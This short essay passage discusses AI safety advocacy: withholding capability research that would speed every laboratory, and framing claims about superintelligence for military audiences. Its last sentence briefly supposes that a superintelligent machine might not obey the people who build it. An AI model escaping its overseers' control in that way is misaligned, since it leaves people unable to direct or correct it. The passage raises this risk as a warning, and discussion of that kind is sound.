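Withholding technical details can still help. A safety researcher who discovers a cheaper way to train powerful models has a good reason not to publish it, because publishing would help every laboratory at once. Advocates can also choose which claims to stress to which audience. Telling generals that the first country to build a superintelligence will win every future war gives them a reason to want one, and many of them may not believe that yet. An advocate who thinks the claim is true can still tell them, but should spend at least as long explaining why the machine might not obey them.
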